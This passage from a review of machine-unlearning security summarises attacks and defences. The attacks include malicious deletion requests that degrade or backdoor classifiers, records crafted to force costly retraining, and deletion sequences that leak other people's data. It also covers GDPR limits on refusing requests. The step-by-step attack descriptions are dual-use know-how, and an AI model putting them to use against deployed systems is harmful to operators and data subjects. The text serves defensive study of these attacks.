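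In the *FedMUA* defence, the server multiplies unusually large updates by a fixed number $\lambda$, because malicious clients sent larger gradients than honest ones in the early training rounds. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the attack still succeeded 35% of the time on Purchase, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10. Two existing defences did worse. Adversarial training left an average success rate of 65% even when 90% of the training samples were adversarial, and an anomaly detector reduced the rate by only 20% on average.

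The paper describes an update as suspicious if it exceeds the upper quartile. Taken literally, that rule would shrink about a quarter of the updates in every round, even those with no attacker. Honest clients with unusual data would lose influence. An attacker who knew the rule could also send smaller updates over more rounds, which the paper does not test.

### Repairing the model with similar records

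Jasiorski and colleagues propose a repair called healing. Before training, the operator sets aside some records as spares. When someone deletes a record, the operator finds the most similar spare and trains the model on it, usually together with the remaining training data. This could help against selection attacks because it replaces some of the information the attacker removed.

In the experiments, the reserve held 30% of the training data. One representative model was 78.2% accurate after Fisher forgetting removed the 25 MNIST images with the worst scores. One pass of healing raised its accuracy to 98.7%, the same as retraining. The model damaged by influence unlearning improved from 11.7% to 74.7% after one pass and 87.7% after five.

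Much of the recovery seems to come from the extra training rather than the choice of spares. With randomly chosen spares, the second model reached 65.7% after one pass and 92.7% after five, and the five-pass result was better than with similar spares. In tests on three datasets, training on the remaining data alone sometimes gave the best result. The reported figures are the best of several settings, so an operator who had to choose a setting in advance might do worse.

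### Guarantees for requests that depend on earlier updates

Many guarantees for certified unlearning assume that requesters choose what to delete without looking at the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Gupta and colleagues, shows that this assumption matters even for SISA. After a deletion, SISA keeps its original random assignment of records to shards, whereas retraining from scratch would shuffle the remaining records. If requesters can infer the assignment from the published models, they can delete records mainly from one shard, and the result no longer has the same distribution as retraining.

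The paper's solution uses differential privacy, which adds randomness so that published models reveal little about the algorithm's hidden random choices. This turns a guarantee for fixed requests into one for adaptive requests. The paper acknowledges that the constants in its bounds are rarely useful in practice.

*Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives a related result that shows how the guarantee weakens. Suppose an algorithm satisfies a deletion guarantee of $\epsilon_{dd}$ for fixed requests and protects the remaining records with a privacy guarantee of $\epsilon_{dp}$, where smaller numbers are stronger. If the requester uses $p$ published models to choose what to delete, the guarantee becomes

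$$\epsilon_{dd} + p \, \epsilon_{dp}$$

With values of 0.5 and 0.1, a requester who uses 20 models weakens the guarantee from 0.5 to 2.5. The paper also proves that its definition of deletion requires some privacy for the remaining records.

These guarantees limit how much the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one, but they don't limit the loss of accuracy. In Cianfarani and Cohen's CIFAR-10 experiment, the adaptive requester did far more harm than random deletions, even with full retraining.

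### Attacks on computing costs and other people's privacy

An attacker can make deletion expensive with requests that pass both a membership check and every accuracy test. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, in *Hard to Forget* (2022), attacked a certified method for linear models that makes quick approximate updates and keeps a running limit on their accumulated error, $\beta$. After each deletion, the limit grows:

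$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma \, \lVert X \rVert \, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert \, \lVert X \Delta\theta \rVert$$

Here $X$ contains the features of the remaining records, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. When $\beta$ passes a threshold, the operator has to retrain from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as a quick update. Before training, the attacker contributes records altered slightly so that deleting them makes $\Delta\theta$ large.

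On MNIST images of 3s and 8s, the operator could process an average of 132 ordinary deletions before retraining, but only 8 malicious ones. At those rates, 500 requests would cause about 55 full retrainings instead of 4. The model's accuracy before any deletion was 95.5% with the attacker's records and 95.4% without them.

The attack worked about as well when the attacker had not seen the model's training data. The interval was 7.9 deletions when the attacker used substitute images from the same source, compared with 8.2 when the attacker knew the real data. On the full MNIST dataset, the intervals were 19.0 with substitute images and 18.5 with the real data. However, the attacker still knew the type of model, and linear models trained on similar data are probably much more alike than neural networks are.

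Stronger regularisation helps but reduces accuracy. In one comparison, it increased the interval under attack from 8 deletions to 512 but lowered the unattacked model's accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%. Marchant and colleagues also consider removing highly influential records before training, but some honest records are naturally influential too.

Even a correctly performed deletion can expose the data of people who never made a request. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, by Cohen and colleagues, gives an example using medians. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros, and a company publishes the median, 40. If the person earning 60 asks for deletion and the company uses the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 30, which is another person's salary.

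Publishing an exact median already harms privacy, so the paper constructs a task whose answer an operator could safely publish once with some noise. The task is to count the numbers whose frequency in a dataset leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker contributes a multiple of three copies of every number, while each number appears at most once in other people's data. The attacker then deletes two copies of the number 7. If someone else has a 7, the remainder is now 2 and the published count goes up. If nobody does, the remainder is 1 and the count stays the same. Deleting a third copy resets the test. When the answers are noisy, the attacker can test many numbers at once and combine the results.

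This version requires the attacker to own very many records. For another specially designed task, the paper proves that an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset using a number of records that grows arbitrarily slowly with the dataset's size. These tasks are unlike image classification, so the theorem does not show that the same attack works on ordinary neural networks. But it shows that perfect retraining is not enough to protect everyone else's privacy. The paper proposes requiring instead that someone who sees the original model and makes deletions learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what that model and the deleted records already reveal.

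### Refusing a request when deletion is a right

An operator who suspects an attack may not be free to refuse the deletion request. The GDPR requires organisations to erase personal data "without undue delay" when the right to erasure applies. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission as a case where the duty to delete extended to trained models. They also quote 2020 draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator warned that erasure might require retraining or deleting a model.

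False alarms make refusal harder to justify. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious requests while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 malicious and 4,995 honest ones. If the operator refused every flagged request, more than 98% of the refused requests would be honest. Even this hypothetical detector is far better than the image checks were against small alterations.

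When a request contains an altered record, the operator can often avoid the conflict by rejecting the submitted version, then finding and deleting the original. If the approximate update fails the release tests, the operator can retrain without the original. This takes more time and computation, and an attacker could exploit it by repeatedly sending requests that trigger it.

Compromise is harder with selection attacks because every record is genuine and its owner may have a right to delete it. Arazzi and colleagues, whose backdoor attack uses only unaltered records in its deletion requests, believe that no defence can fully prevent such attacks. The operator can repair the model with new data, but a repair that restores too much may defeat the purpose of the request. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge this problem with healing, which they describe as suited to cases where unlearning meets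 a formal requirement without really removing the knowledge. That may be acceptable for a common handwritten digit but not for a fact about someone's health.
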